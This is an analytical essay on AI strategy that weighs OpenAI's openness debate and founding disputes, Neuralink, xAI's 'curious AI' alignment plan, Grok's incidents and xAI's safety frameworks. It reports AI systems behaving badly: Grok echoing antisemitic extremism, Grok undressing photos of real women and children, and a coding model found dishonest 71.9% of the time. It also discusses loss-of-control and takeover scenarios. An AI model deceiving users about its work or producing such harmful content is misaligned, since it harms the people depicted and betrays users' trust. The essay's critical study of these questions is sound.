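1. If many people have AI of about the same power, nobody can use it to dominate the rest.
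2. Most people mean well, so with equal tools they can contain the few who don't.
3. The best researchers want to publish, so an open laboratory can hire people who would otherwise work for Google.
4. Therefore a laboratory that shares its work can reach the front of the field and keep anyone from monopolising AGI.

The claim about recruitment has the best evidence. According to Brockman's pay figures from February 2016, the founding team earned $275,000 a year plus a small stake in YC's start-ups. One of them, Wojciech Zaremba, had received a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (Bostrom, 2016) gives a selfish reason for such choices: publishing lets researchers show other employers how good they are, which matters most to talented people early in their careers. But Zaremba and the others may have cared more about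 the mission than about publishing. By January 2018 Brockman admitted that OpenAI was losing people, though "pretty much only" over pay.

Whether sharing stops anyone from dominating depends on what is scarce. Bostrom has a simple model for the case in which ideas are scarce. Suppose that AGI needs k more ideas, that each researcher has a given idea at a rate of r per year, and that a team of n people works for y years without seeing anyone else's work. Its chance of success is

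P = (1 − e^(−r × n × y))^k

If r is 0.01 and the work lasts ten years, one person has a 9.5% chance of finding any given idea and a team of ten has a 63% chance. The team is about seven times as likely as the individual to succeed when one idea is missing, and about 13,000 times as likely when five are missing. Secrecy strongly favours the largest laboratory. If everyone publishes, the shared stock of ideas grows until only one is missing, and small groups have a chance in proportion to their size. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it shows what OpenAI's founders stood to gain by getting everyone to publish.

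It also has a less welcome implication for them. If computers are already powerful enough when somebody publishes the second-to-last idea, a small, unnoticed group could supply the last one and take the lead alone. If computing power is scarcer than ideas, publishing the ideas leaves the advantage with whoever owns the most computers, which in 2015 was very likely a company like Google.

The claim that good users can contain bad ones assumes that defence is about as easy as attack. Altman told Levy that humans already protect themselves from villains "by the fact that most humans are good". Bostrom's counterexample is an engineered microbe that is cheap to make and very expensive to protect against. If a billion people could make one and one in a million of them wanted to, there would be a thousand attackers, and everyone else's good intentions would not stop the disease. He also doubted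 that many AI systems would keep one another in check, because they might all have the same flaw if they came from the same published code.

### Dr. Good and Dr. Amoral

Levy had asked the founders whether a villain, "Dr. Evil", might use OpenAI's work. Alexander thought this was the wrong worry because it assumed someone could use a superintelligence "as if it were a microwave". He would be relieved if anyone could control the first superintelligence.

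He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests his AI until he is confident it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who doesn't. Skipping the tests makes Dr. Amoral faster, so he would win if the two were otherwise equal. The hope is that the best researchers join Dr. Good and give him a large enough lead to finish testing. But if Dr. Good publishes his work as he goes, Dr. Amoral can download the design and switch it on before the tests are done.

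Bostrom made the same objection more precisely, arguing that openness strengthens everyone's incentive to hurry. Suppose that a safety mechanism takes six months to build and test, and nobody can start on it until the rest of the system works. A laboratory two years ahead can take the six months and keep its lead. If it has shared its code and competitors are only weeks behind, it would fall behind by waiting, and the more competitors there are, the more likely it is that at least one will go ahead without the mechanism. Safety measures that slow the AI down create the same problem. A leader with a big advantage could run a safe system at a hundredth of the speed for a while, but in a close race it would lose by doing so.

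Alexander thought that if AI improved slowly and people could easily control it, sharing it would prevent a monopoly at little risk. But he feared a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from the level of a cow to far beyond human in weeks. He then asked which future the founders were trying to prevent. If AI advances slowly, he argued, governments can break up a company that grows too powerful. If it advances so fast that its owner could defeat the US military before the government noticed, that is a hard takeoff, when publishing is most dangerous. He concluded that the benefit of openness was too small in either case to justify the risk of extinction.

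This is a good argument, but it relies heavily on governments. Even without a hard takeoff, a company could gain power over a decade with a government's approval, or gain it faster than courts can hear an antitrust case. Krakovna reported in *Clopen AI* (August 2016) that AI safety researchers disagreed about openness, and wrote that many people were "justifiably afraid of concentrating power".

Bill Hibbard, who had campaigned for transparency in AI, replied to Alexander in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). He argued that the first human-level AI would need very large computing resources, and he wanted public opinion to turn against large secret projects. If so, Dr. Amoral couldn't simply download a design and run it at home. The development of AI since then supports Hibbard, as the largest training runs now take enormous data centres. But his reply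 also weakens the founders' case, because sharing the designs with everyone does not spread power widely if only a few organisations can run the most powerful systems.

Bostrom suggested a compromise in which a laboratory would share its work early and stop later, since anything published long before AGI would probably have spread by then anyway. He thought developers should share safety techniques in any case, and that outsiders might spot dangers that a laboratory's own staff had talked themselves out of seeing. But he pointed out that a promise of openness that can be withdrawn at the critical moment "cannot serve as a credible commitment" to share the benefits of AGI, which was the main reason to want openness.

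### "Yup"

OpenAI's founders had already adopted this compromise in private. On 2 January 2016, someone emailed Musk to congratulate him on landing a rocket, and added that open-sourcing AI would not solve the safety problem and might increase the danger. The email linked to Alexander's essay, and Musk forwarded it to his colleagues.

Sutskever replied the same morning. He accepted that in a hard takeoff, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. As AI came closer, he wrote, "it will make sense to start being less open". He said the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI after it was built, "but it's totally OK to not share the science". For now, he thought sharing everything was the right strategy "for recruitment purposes". Musk answered, "Yup."

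Sutskever's only stated reason for sharing the science was that it helped OpenAI hire. He didn't repeat the founders' public claim that wide access would keep anyone from dominating. Three weeks before Sutskever wrote this in January, Altman had told Levy in an interview that anything the group developed would be "available to everyone".

The founders disclosed some of their reservations. According to the launch statement, researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish", which is weaker than a requirement. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for *Wired* saying that it might be better not to share a potentially dangerous technology immediately, and Musk approved it. Copies of the launch statement also differ in whether they include the word "safely". In the version that Conn (2015) posted in *OpenAI Announced* on the day of the launch, AI was to be as widely distributed "as is possible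 safely", while OpenAI's page now has "as possible". Alexander quoted the statement without "safely" six days after the launch, so the shorter wording isn't a recent edit.

In April 2018 Altman sent Musk a draft of OpenAI's charter, which predicted that safety and security concerns would reduce its "traditional publishing in the future". Musk replied, "Sounds fine." He can't fairly claim that OpenAI promised to publish everything forever. But he agreed to secrecy for the sake of safety, and nothing in these emails shows him agreeing that OpenAI could also withhold its work to protect its profits.

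Publishing can also serve a company's interests. Willison (2026) quotes an October 2022 email in which Altman proposed to OpenAI's board that the company release a small language model before a competitor did. Altman expected this to discourage others from releasing similar models and to make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". People would have gained a free model, but there might have been fewer independent developers.

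### The need for capital

During 2017 OpenAI's leaders concluded that donations couldn't pay for AGI. Sutskever explained the problem to Musk that June. Until recently, a large cluster of computers had let a laboratory run more experiments but not bigger ones, so universities could still compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of processors in one experiment, so the smallest cluster a laboratory needed to stay competitive had grown by a factor of 10 to 100.

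In July, OpenAI had 600 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train neural networks, and Sutskever estimated that the Google Brain research group had around 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and $5 million to $6 million to run over the next year. Donors could have covered that. But he expected spending to grow exponentially every year, and thought that building AGI would require up to $10 billion of hardware, about 75 times what the nonprofit ever raised in donations.

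Musk seems to have agreed that a nonprofit might be the wrong structure. After a meeting on 13 July, Brockman wrote that Musk had said the nonprofit was right early on but might not be now. Musk's own emails support this account. A week later he forwarded an article about China's plans for AI and called it "maybe another reason to change course". On 11 August, when OpenAI's program beat leading human players in one-on-one matches of the video game Dota 2, he said it was time for "the next step".

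### Who would control it

The founders then spent about six weeks negotiating the terms of a for-profit company. OpenAI published its account, *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, while Musk was suing it. OpenAI (2024) says that he demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the post of chief executive. It also says that he told the others on a call that he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars, though only OpenAI's account supports this. The evidence that he demanded a majority is a 4 September message between Brockman and Shivon Zilis, who acted as Musk's liaison, describing him as "fairly non-negotiable" about holding between 50% and 60%.

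Musk set out his terms for the board on 13 September: he would appoint four directors, and Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". The board would grow to 12 members and probably 16, so his share of the votes would fall from 57% to 25%, which he called his minimum comfort level.

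However, the board could add a director only if all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two of Musk's four appointees could have blocked every addition, so his control would have shrunk only if he allowed it. His three partners would have had the same veto but less reason to use it.

Two days later, according to OpenAI, Musk's wealth manager registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. as the new company. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose, named in its charter, alongside profit. Musk had evidently accepted by then that OpenAI could pursue its mission through a business.

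On 20 September Brockman and Sutskever drew back, telling Musk in an email headed "Honest Thoughts" that his structure gave him "a path where you end up with unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want this, but the negotiation had persuaded them that control mattered a great deal to him. They saw no sense in founding OpenAI to prevent a dictatorship and then creating a structure that would allow Musk to become a dictator.

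They were nearly as critical of Altman. They didn't understand why he cared so much about becoming chief executive, since his reasons kept changing, and they asked whether AGI was really his main motive. They also blamed themselves for neglecting the question of control because they had been thinking about their shares.

Musk replied within minutes, "Guys, I've had enough." They could leave and start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit, but he would stop paying until they committed to stay. Otherwise, he said, he was a fool "essentially providing free funding for you to create a startup". Within two days, Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to keep the nonprofit and knew they would have to guarantee it. Altman had written that he was "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

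OpenAI and Musk later relied on different parts of this exchange. OpenAI points out, correctly, that Musk had been willing to turn it into a business that he would run. Musk could answer, also correctly, that he asked for a nonprofit once the talks failed, and that his partners agreed to one while they still hoped for his money. The emails don't support the claim that he objected to a for-profit OpenAI on principle in 2017, but they show he had grounds for expecting it to stay a nonprofit. The courts were later asked to decide whether that expectation had any legal force.

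### Tesla, and Musk's exit

Going back to a nonprofit did not raise any money. Altman thought donors might give tens of millions of dollars, while Brockman and Sutskever hoped for hundreds of millions. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, in which OpenAI would sell digital tokens to the public. OpenAI's safety staff were worried about the idea, and Musk refused to support it because he thought it would destroy the laboratory's credibility.

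On 31 January Musk wrote that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". The same day Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had moved to Tesla, sent him an analysis arguing that progress came mainly from computing power and data, and that OpenAI couldn't pay for enough of either. Karpathy thought that publishing might even be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance at once and apply it on a much larger scale.

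There was already an example of this. The previous July, Sutskever had proudly reported that DeepMind had used an OpenAI algorithm to teach simulated figures to run obstacle courses. This could be seen as the contribution to science that OpenAI had promised, but to Karpathy, a charity with a few hundred GPUs was doing free research for the company it was meant to counterbalance. His objection doesn't depend on a hard takeoff or a careless villain, and there is no good answer to it in the founders' argument unless an open laboratory can also match its competitors' computing power.

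Karpathy proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla. OpenAI's researchers would help finish a self-driving system, Tesla would sell more cars, and the revenue would pay for AGI research. Musk forwarded the email to Brockman and Sutskever, commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". He wrote that only Tesla gave OpenAI a chance of rivaling Google, and that even this chance was small but not zero. According to OpenAI, he offered an immediate budget of $1 billion, which would rise exponentially.

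OpenAI says that its staff did not want to work at Tesla. Brockman and Sutskever had given a better reason the previous September, when they discussed buying a chip company through Tesla. They said that Tesla has a duty to maximise its shareholders' returns, which isn't OpenAI's mission. A merger would have replaced dependence on Google with dependence on another public company, led by Musk, whose control they had just refused. Brockman told Musk that he preferred to expand OpenAI, to "try our best to remain a non-profit", and to keep what he called the moral high ground.

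Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018. According to OpenAI, he encouraged them to find their own way to raise billions and said that he would work on advanced AI at Tesla. A month later, Zilis reminded him that he was still technically a director and needed to send a one-line resignation.

Musk kept reading Altman's updates. In December 2018 he put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google at "0%. Not 1%", unless its execution and resources changed dramatically. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote. His estimate was conditional, and OpenAI did change its resources dramatically, though people sometimes quote the estimate as a failed prediction. In March 2019 Altman sent him the announcement of a new company, controlled by the nonprofit, that would take investors' money and cap their returns. Musk asked Altman to make clear that Musk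 had no financial interest in it.

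## Build it himself: Neuralink and xAI

In 2016, while still funding OpenAI, Musk founded Neuralink to connect brains to computers. Seven years later he founded xAI to build an AI that would be safe because it was curious. Both companies follow a fourth view of how to make AI beneficial, which is that someone who worries about AI and thinks he knows how to make it safe should build it himself. Doing so helps only if the design would make people safer, and Musk has given an argument for each of his designs.

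### Why Musk wanted brain implants

At a conference in California in June 2016, Musk said that at any rate of progress AI would leave people far behind. Even a friendly superintelligence would be so much cleverer than people that it would make them like pets, and he didn't want to be a "house cat". He thought the best solution might be to give the brain an extra layer of AI. In Dubai the following February, he said that the main obstacle was the speed of the connection, particularly from the brain to the machine. Computers could exchange a trillion bits a second, while someone typing on a phone managed about ten.

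The argument has three premises:

1. AI will leave people behind unless they join with it.
2. They can't join with it now mainly because the brain sends information out so slowly.
3. An implant can raise that speed enough to matter.

Most people who worry about superintelligence would accept the first premise, or at least the part about being left behind. The second fairly describes using a phone, since a person can read a page in a minute or two but may need ten minutes to type one. The third is an engineering question, and Neuralink now has some measurements relevant to it.

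### How fast the implants are

Neuralink has been testing its implant in people with paralysis since January 2024. According to Contrary Research, which studies companies for investors, the device records signals from the motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement. Software then turns these signals into cursor movements.

Engineers measure the result in bits per second. Someone who picks the right square from a grid of 1,024 once every second is sending 10 bits per second, because singling out one square takes ten yes-or-no answers. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives 8 to 10 bits per second as the usual rate for an able-bodied person with a mouse. Several of Neuralink's participants have beaten that, and one passed 10 in his first week. Others have typed 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements on a keyboard, and Neuralink is aiming for 140,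 the speed of conversation.

These results are impressive for people who can't move their hands, but the rates are only about what Musk complained of in 2017. If a word carries roughly 10 bits, even 140 words a minute is only about 23 bits per second, which anyone who can talk already manages.

In its *Clinical Study*, Neuralink's competitor Paradromics reports more than 200 bits per second in its own benchmark, and says this is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink has shown in trials. If that is right, electrodes can carry far more than a mouse can, but that doesn't mean a person can decide what to say 20 times as fast. The computer in Musk's comparison would still send five billion times as much as a person sending 200 bits per second.

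### Would a faster connection give people control?

In the off-switch game, the person tells the robot to go ahead or to stop, which takes a single bit. Whether the robot should defer to her depends on how often she is wrong, and a faster connection wouldn't reduce her errors. Suppose an AI hands an engineer a 2,000-page design for a chemical plant. An implant would let her answer "no" faster, but typing it takes only a second, while finding the flaw in the design might take her months.

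Speed could help in other ways. A machine in an assistance game infers a person's preferences from her behavior, so it would learn them sooner if she could tell it more. Someone with hundreds of AI assistants might also be glad to answer their questions without typing. These benefits are real as long as she understands the questions, but the argument was about machines that have surpassed her in intelligence.

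Musk might reply that he meant the AI to be part of the person, not a separate machine she supervises, so it would have no reason to overrule her. But nearly all of the thinking would then happen in the artificial part, and someone would still have to make sure its goals matched hers, which is the alignment problem.

Musk no longer seems to think people can keep control of AI. In February 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that it was difficult to imagine humans being in charge of AI if they had 1% of all intelligence. If there were a million times more silicon intelligence than biological, he said, it would be "foolish to assume that there's any way to maintain control". He was talking about AI generally rather than implants, but a fast connection to the brain wouldn't change those proportions.

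Neuralink is also moving slowly compared with Musk's forecast for AI. In the same interview, he said that AI might exceed the sum of human intelligence in five or six years, which would be 2031 or 2032. Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026. Seven of them were in Britain and had their surgery between October and December 2025, according to UCLH BRC's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial*. A blog post by the shop Basenor, *Neuralink Reaches 26th Patient in Ongoing Brain-Computer Interface Trials* (2026), repeats a claim on X that there were 26 by June.

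That number would have to grow more than eightfold every year to reach a million people by the middle of 2031. A million would still be only one person in 8,000, and everyone else would be left behind by both the machines and the people with implants. Neuralink must also finish its early feasibility study and run a larger trial before regulators can approve the device even for paralysis. Contrary Research says that Neuralink plans to explore implants for enhancing healthy people at a later stage. If superintelligence took until 2080, the objection about timing would mostly disappear, but the objection about control would remain.

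### The argument for a curious AI

Musk's second argument is about what goals a superintelligence should have, since people's future depends on those goals if they can't control it. In April 2023, a few weeks after signing the pause letter, he announced that he would start TruthGPT. "An AI that cares about understanding the universe is unlikely to annihilate humans," he said in Fox News' *Elon Musk sits down exclusively with Tucker Carlson*. His reason was that humans are an interesting part of the universe. When he launched xAI that July, Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity".

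Musk had two reasons for choosing curiosity over morality, both quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023). The first was that anyone who programs morality into an AI has to decide whose morality to use. The second was a theory called the Waluigi effect, named after Luigi's villainous double in Nintendo's games. It holds that an AI that has learned exactly what good behaviour is can easily flip into the opposite.

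He gave his fullest version to Patel. In outline:

1. xAI can train Grok to make understanding the universe its central aim.
2. Nobody can understand the universe without existing and being intelligent, so Grok would want intelligence to last and spread.
3. One of the things it would want to find out is what becomes of humanity.
4. Killing everyone would destroy that information and gain very little.
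5. So Grok would keep humanity going, and help it to expand.

Patel asked why the AI wouldn't turn people into something more interesting. Musk replied that eliminating humanity would yield only slightly more robots, all much alike, and that a universe with people in it has more variety. Astronomy supports his first point, since Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light, and a machine that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving people their planet. This is the strongest part of his argument, but a new superintelligence would have to start with the power stations and factories on Earth, which people are using.

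### Interest is not care

Alexander objects that when scientists take an interest in fruit flies, it "rarely ends well for the fruit flies". A curious AI might find suffering more interesting than happiness, or make half of humanity happy and keep the other half miserable as a control group. It might also learn all it wanted to know about happy people and move on. Scientists have built colonies of contented rats to see what would happen, he writes, and went back to less pleasant experiments once they knew. Or the AI might scan everybody, discard the originals and study simulations, which would take fewer resources.

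In July 2025, Musk said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he would like to be alive to see it even if it wasn't (Hetzner, 2025, *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity*). If Musk, who calls himself "very pro-human", would find the end of humanity interesting to watch, a superintelligence without his loyalty to humans could too.

Patel pointed out that people are trying to understand the universe but aren't helping chimpanzees expand. Musk answered that people could have exterminated chimpanzees but had set up protected zones for them instead. Those zones exist because some people care about chimpanzees, and curiosity also put chimpanzees in laboratories for decades. When xAI launched, Dazed (2023) similarly pointed out that curiosity about nature hasn't stopped humans from wiping out whole species.

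An AI that found people endlessly interesting would have some reason to keep them alive, but much less reason to treat them well or leave them free. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, a companion page to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objects that happy, healthy, free humans are not an efficient way to produce truths. Musk's point about resources doesn't answer this objection, because a small captive population would preserve most of the information while using even fewer of them.

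Musk hopes for a future like the one in Iain Banks's Culture novels, where superintelligent machines run a civilisation in which people live comfortably. When Patel suggested that Musk was in some sense a doomer, and that the best humans could hope for was to be kept around because they were interesting, Musk said he was just trying to be realistic. People who think it would be an existential catastrophe for humanity to permanently lose its say in its future would find it hard to call this a safety plan.

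### Training the goal into the machine

The argument also depends on its first premise, that xAI can give Grok the goal it intends. Developers can reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many different goals would produce the same behaviour in training. Alexander imagines an AI that passes every test of curiosity by exploring the jungles of Guatemala and sending probes to Neptune. It might really want to know the position of every atom in the solar system, and would then do best to empty it. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because they complicate matters. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, a LessWrong post, points out that people mostly want truths because truths help them get something else. An AI with a quite different goal would therefore look curious too.

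Patel put this to Musk with the example of scientists who made discoveries for the Nazis and the Soviet Union. They sought the truth about physics, but nobody would have wanted them to become more powerful because of it. Musk said that such people were trapped in a system, and that the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun had only wanted to go to the Moon. But von Braun built working rocket weapons for the Nazis.

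Musk then said that reality is the best verifier because an AI can't fool physics; a rocket engine, for example, either works or blows up. Patel replied that an AI could get the physics right and still lie to people about what it had built, and Musk answered that people already fool one another all the time. His answer to a question about xAI's technical approach was better. He wants "debuggers" that trace a mistake or an attempted deception back through the network to the training that caused it, and he credited Anthropic with good work on this. Such tools would help with any goal, so they are not a reason to prefer curiosity.

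Musk's general defence is that these are "only probabilities" and that trying is better than not trying. That would be persuasive if the alternative were to give an AI no goal, but Alexander compares curiosity with obedience. An AI that follows orders can be told to be curious, and told to stop if it starts dissecting people. An AI that puts curiosity first may ignore the order to stop because it has no interest in it. Curiosity is also the kind of fixed objective that Russell wants machines to do without, and nobody can take it back if it turns out to be the wrong one.

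Alexander grants that programming one culture's morals into an AI feels "creepy", and that Musk is trying not to make himself a dictator. But choosing curiosity also means choosing a goal on everyone's behalf. Alexander had seen little evidence for the Waluigi effect, and if it were real, it could equally turn a curious AI into one that preferred moon rocks to people.

### What Grok did

In July 2025 xAI told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were "well substantiated". Grok called itself "MechaHitler" on X and made antisemitic accusations. xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions, active for about 16 hours, which had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. Musk said Grok had been "too eager to please and be manipulated". That week a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting the president, and Poland's government said it would report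 xAI to the European Commission.

Grok's Nazi claims are weak evidence about what a superintelligence would want. They are better evidence about the first premise, because xAI had asked Grok for well-founded claims. Grok also sometimes answered as if it were Musk. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, xAI eventually had to order Grok not to look up what Musk, the company or Grok itself had said about controversial topics, and a truth-seeking AI shouldn't need that instruction.

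Musk concluded that the problem was in the underlying model and proposed training new versions on cleaner data. He sounded less worried about data in April 2026, when a lawyer for OpenAI suggested in court that Grok had learned from racist and sexist material. Musk replied that reading such things doesn't mean "you'll become racist or sexist", according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*.

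The second scandal hurt more people. Around New Year 2026, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to undress them or put them in bikinis. xAI first restricted image generation on X to paying users, then said it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothing. Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors that Grok had made. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot, and the British regulator Ofcom, the European Commission and California's attorney general opened investigations.

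This failure has little to do with curiosity. Grok did what its users asked, and xAI had not stopped it, even though developers had known for years that people would ask image generators for this.

Three people who had worked on safety at xAI, including its head of product safety, announced their departures at around the same time. Nobody has shown that they left because of the images. When former employees complained that xAI neglected safety, Musk replied in February that safety was everyone's job and that he didn't want a powerless department to reassure outsiders. The blogger Zvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, called his mood in these discussions "megatilt", from the poker term for a player who has lost his temper. Musk's concern is reasonable, since companies do create powerless safety departments, but making safety everyone's job makes it hard to find out who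 decided to release an image editor that undressed people.

### From public benefit to SpaceX

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. The company had dropped that status by May 2024 without announcing it. In April 2026, Axios reported, Musk testified that the only way to keep AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money on it. He later acknowledged that xAI was for-profit.

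He avoided explaining how the two fitted together because xAI by then belonged to SpaceX, which had to limit what it said while preparing to go public. Fortune put the combined company's value at $1.25 trillion when SpaceX bought xAI in February. Musk gave computing power as the reason for the merger, according to *‘Space-based AI is obviously the only way to scale’* (Condon and O'Brien, 2026). The merger may help xAI train larger models, but it gives outsiders no new way to check them.

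### xAI's risk framework

In a draft risk framework dated 10 February 2025, xAI covered only future models "not currently in development" and promised an update within three months. xAI dated the finished version 20 August 2025, more than three months late. It also published its first model card that month, nearly two years after the first Grok. (A model card, or system card, is a developer's report on what a model can do and how it performed in safety tests.)

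The framework would accept a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's answers to the same question asked neutrally and under pressure to lie. This is a remarkably low standard for a company whose safety theory rests on seeking the truth. It is also hard to reconcile with Musk's later remark to Patel that the lesson of *2001: A Space Odyssey* was not to make an AI lie. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks developers' safety practices, objected to the choice of test. In AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, he wrote that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment, so a better score wouldn't have reassured him much.

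A week after publishing the framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a programming model that had been dishonest 71.9% of the time. A postscript to the LessWrong version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* quotes xAI's reasons for releasing it anyway. xAI said that the model had weaker dangerous capabilities than Grok 4 and that it didn't expect many people to use the model as a general assistant. The first reason is somewhat convincing, but the second is odd, because a programming agent often works unsupervised and its user relies on it to report honestly whether the code passed its tests.

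In its version of 30 December 2025, xAI kept the honesty threshold and stated another, that a model should answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. That limit is not very strict for someone who can ask again, because if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, at least one of 14 attempts would probably succeed. Real attempts aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide. Filters are supposed to block detailed help with specific steps towards a weapon, and xAI chose those steps with outside experts. xAI called scenarios in which people lose control of AI "speculative and difficult to precisely specify", and treated public scrutiny of Grok on X as a way of finding problems early.

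Testing has improved since the first model card. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card*, dated 7 April 2026, covers malicious use and loss of control, and assesses the model's abilities in weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. Three weeks later, Musk replied "Why would it be a card?" when OpenAI's lawyer asked him in court about OpenAI's "safety card".

### The AI Safety Index

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave xAI an F in its *AI Safety Index*, which compares nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The institute's staff collect public documents, benchmark results and news reports, and send each company a survey. Seven outside experts then grade the areas they know, against fixed standards rather than against other companies, and the institute averages the grades.

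| Area | xAI | Best grade of the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D- | C+ |
| Current harms | F | B- |
| Safety frameworks | D | B- |
| Existential safety | F | D+ |
| Governance and accountability | F | B |
| Information sharing | D | B+ |

xAI's average was 0.65 on a scale where a C is worth 2. It came seventh, ahead of DeepSeek and Mistral. In the previous edition it had come fourth, in a group with grades of D or D-, as Fortune (2025) reported. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the leading companies had also weakened earlier promises to pause.

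The reviewers found some useful thinking about threats in xAI's framework, but "gaping holes" in its testing, including no data on whether Grok could do AI research. They saw no evidence of a meaningful safety team or of a procedure that would stop a release if a model crossed a threshold. Under current harms, they cited the sexualised images. The institute also recorded that xAI had committed to military work "without ideological constraints". Musk had signed a pledge in 2018 not to help make lethal autonomous weapons. Military work doesn't necessarily break that pledge, but the phrase is far from its spirit.

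The institute is hardly hostile to Musk. He paid for its first grants, and Russell, one of the reviewers, received the largest project grant. The grade may still be somewhat unfair. xAI didn't answer the survey, for the first time since the index began, and the Future of Life Institute admits that it can't easily tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little. One indicator is whether a company endorsed the institute's own call for a ban on superintelligence, which a competent developer might reject.

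xAI does better when its models are rated rather than the company itself. EuroSafeAI's *Research Output* scores models out of 100 on four tests based partly on European law. Grok 4.1 Fast received 66 and a B, one point below Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Grok 4.20 Multi-Agent received 60 and a C. So Grok may be closer to its competitors in its answers than xAI is in managing risk, although the later model did worse.

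The index also covers evidence only up to 3 June, four weeks before xAI replaced its framework. In the version of 30 June 2026, xAI made hacking a main area of risk and added harmful manipulation as a risk. It now plans for attempts by governments to steal its models, whereas the December version claimed only enough security to stop a motivated thief without state backing. xAI also promises a full risk assessment at least once a year and says it will release a model only if it judges the risk acceptable.

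That last promise addresses one of the reviewers' complaints, at least in writing. But xAI also removed its numerical limits for lying and restricted questions, and left itself to decide what is acceptable. Under the old rules, anyone who read the model card could see that Grok Code Fast 1 had failed, but outsiders would now have to rely on xAI's judgment.

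## Does adding another AI company make a good outcome likelier?

xAI's poor grades don't settle whether Musk was right to start the company, because it might still do good by keeping its rivals from winning outright. A perfect safety record wouldn't have settled it either, if xAI had made everyone else hurry. Both possibilities depend on how other developers respond to a new competitor, and people who disagree about OpenAI and xAI mostly disagree about that.

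### The case for a counterweight

Musk has said for years that OpenAI was created to counter Google. He called it a "counterweight" to Google in a February 2023 tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), and he repeated this explanation under oath in April 2026, according to Slashdot's *Musk Testifies OpenAI Was Created As Nonprofit To Counter Google*. In *Elon Musk on AI*, he says Google had "more or less a monopoly on AI" when OpenAI was created.

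Musk used the same argument for xAI. Fortune reported that he didn't want a "unipolar" future, in which one company monopolises AI, and that he didn't want to be a spectator because spectators don't decide "the outcome". Fortune (2023) also quoted Kyle Kosic, who moved from OpenAI to xAI, as saying that "the biggest danger of AI is monopolization by a couple of entities".

If only one company had AGI, it could charge what it liked, refuse to serve competitors, or help one government against another. If a second company were nearly as advanced, customers and governments could use its AI instead. Altman has compared AGI to Tolkien's ring of power. His solution, quoted in Euronews (2026), is to share the technology widely and "for no one to have the ring".

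Defenders also believe that a careful developer can do things at the frontier that outsiders can't. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI wrote that it had to be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* reported that the company's best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. Some dangers appear only in such models. For example, researchers can't learn how to contain a model that is skilled at hacking by studying one that can't hack. A company that runs an expensive safety test and still makes money also shows competitors and lawmakers that the test is affordable, which a professor who recommends it can't do.

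The new company doesn't have to win for any of this to work, but it does have to keep up.

### The case against

Yudkowsky gave the harshest verdict, writing on Twitter in 2021 that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival" and ruined a "nascent spirit of cooperation". A LessWrong thread, *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*, quotes his judgement that the net impact of the lives of everyone involved was their contribution to the launch's "huge negative impact", "plus a rounding error". ChatGPT didn't exist yet, so he was condemning the founding of the laboratory and the example it set.

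Contributors to the thread tried to explain how the launch could have done so much damage. One argued that when AGI was close, two leading laboratories would have to coordinate to slow down, which would be harder than one slowing down alone. OpenAI had also published its GPT models and its scaling laws, which describe how language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. This showed other companies what to build and investors what to pay for. The same contributor conceded that more laboratories would probably have appeared anyway, and that OpenAI mainly made this happen sooner.

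Others doubted that the cooperation would have lasted six years even without OpenAI. One of them argued that if large language models do lead to AGI, it was better for OpenAI to build GPT-3 first, because it had far less money than DeepMind. DeepMind could have scaled up much faster after the same discovery, leaving everyone less time to prepare.

Critics also worry that new companies split up the available talent. Most of xAI's first 12 staff, who included Musk, had worked at Google or DeepMind. This objection is weaker than it looks, because spreading researchers over more companies might slow each company down, which people who worry about AI being developed too quickly should welcome. But it also scatters safety researchers, who then have to solve the same problems separately.

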